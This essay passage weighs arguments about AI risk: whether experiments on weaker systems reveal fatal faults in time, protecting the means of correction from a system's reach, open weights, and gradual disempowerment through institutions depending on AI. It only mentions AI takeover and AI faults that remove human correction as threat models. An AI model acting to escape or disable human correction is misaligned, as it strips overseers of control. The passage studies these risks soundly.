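In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says his claim is that experiments will not teach people enough, and that he never claimed they teach nothing. For example, suppose a system has ten faults, each fatal if not found in time, and tests have a 90 percent chance of revealing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At 99 percent per fault, it is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Testers would learn a great deal in both cases, but they would probably survive only in the second.

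Nobody knows the real numbers, or whether a single missed fault would be fatal. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that the two sides disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and that stories about space probes cannot settle the disagreement. The title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2025) critique of the book, points to a further difficulty, which is that years of safe experience count for little against a theory that predicts the decisive fault will stay hidden until nobody can respond.

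That difficulty affects both sides, because people would see a good record with weaker systems even if the third premise were true. Christiano seems closest to the truth. He thinks experiments can teach researchers a lot, but he expects that companies can build valuable products without solving the problem, so failures will not force them to solve it in time. If he is right, the third premise could turn out to be true partly because nobody looked hard enough.

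The conclusion requires only that the premises be reasonably likely. If there is even a modest chance that a fault would end people's ability to correct it, developers cannot rely on correcting it later. They have to protect the means of correction in advance by keeping them out of the system's reach. Engineers could have done this for Viking 1 by storing the antenna program where a battery update could not overwrite it.

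People who accept this still disagree about policy. A ban would limit how many groups can build dangerous systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Open weights illustrate the conflict because they give more people the means of defense, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are released.

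### Losing control without a single failure

People could also lose the ability to correct AI systems without any system taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need human cooperation less, and strikes, votes and consumer boycotts may lose their effect.

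An institution could come to depend on an AI system through steps that each look harmless. If a city replaced the staff who assess benefit claims with an AI system, it could reverse the decision in the first year by rehiring them. Ten years later, the former staff might have retired, nobody might have learned the job, and other agencies might have built their own systems around the city's. Officials might then know exactly what is wrong with the system but have no practical way to run the service without it. If the same thing happened in banks, courts and ministries at once, people might no longer be able to force a change even where one was technically possible.

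This version of the argument replaces the third premise with the claim that no one will have enough reason to stop at any particular step, even if they foresee the trouble. That is plausible for a single business that would lose customers by holding back, but less plausible for a government that still answers to its voters, because it can require every business to hold back together.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions. They take accumulative risks seriously but think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also predict that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

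If that prediction is right, people are protected from AI that works badly. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that works well enough for managers to stop paying anyone to supervise it. The market would then favor removing the people who could have taken over. The city in the example could guard against this by keeping a small office that assesses some claims by hand. The office would look wasteful every year the system worked, but without it the city might be unable to return to manual assessment.
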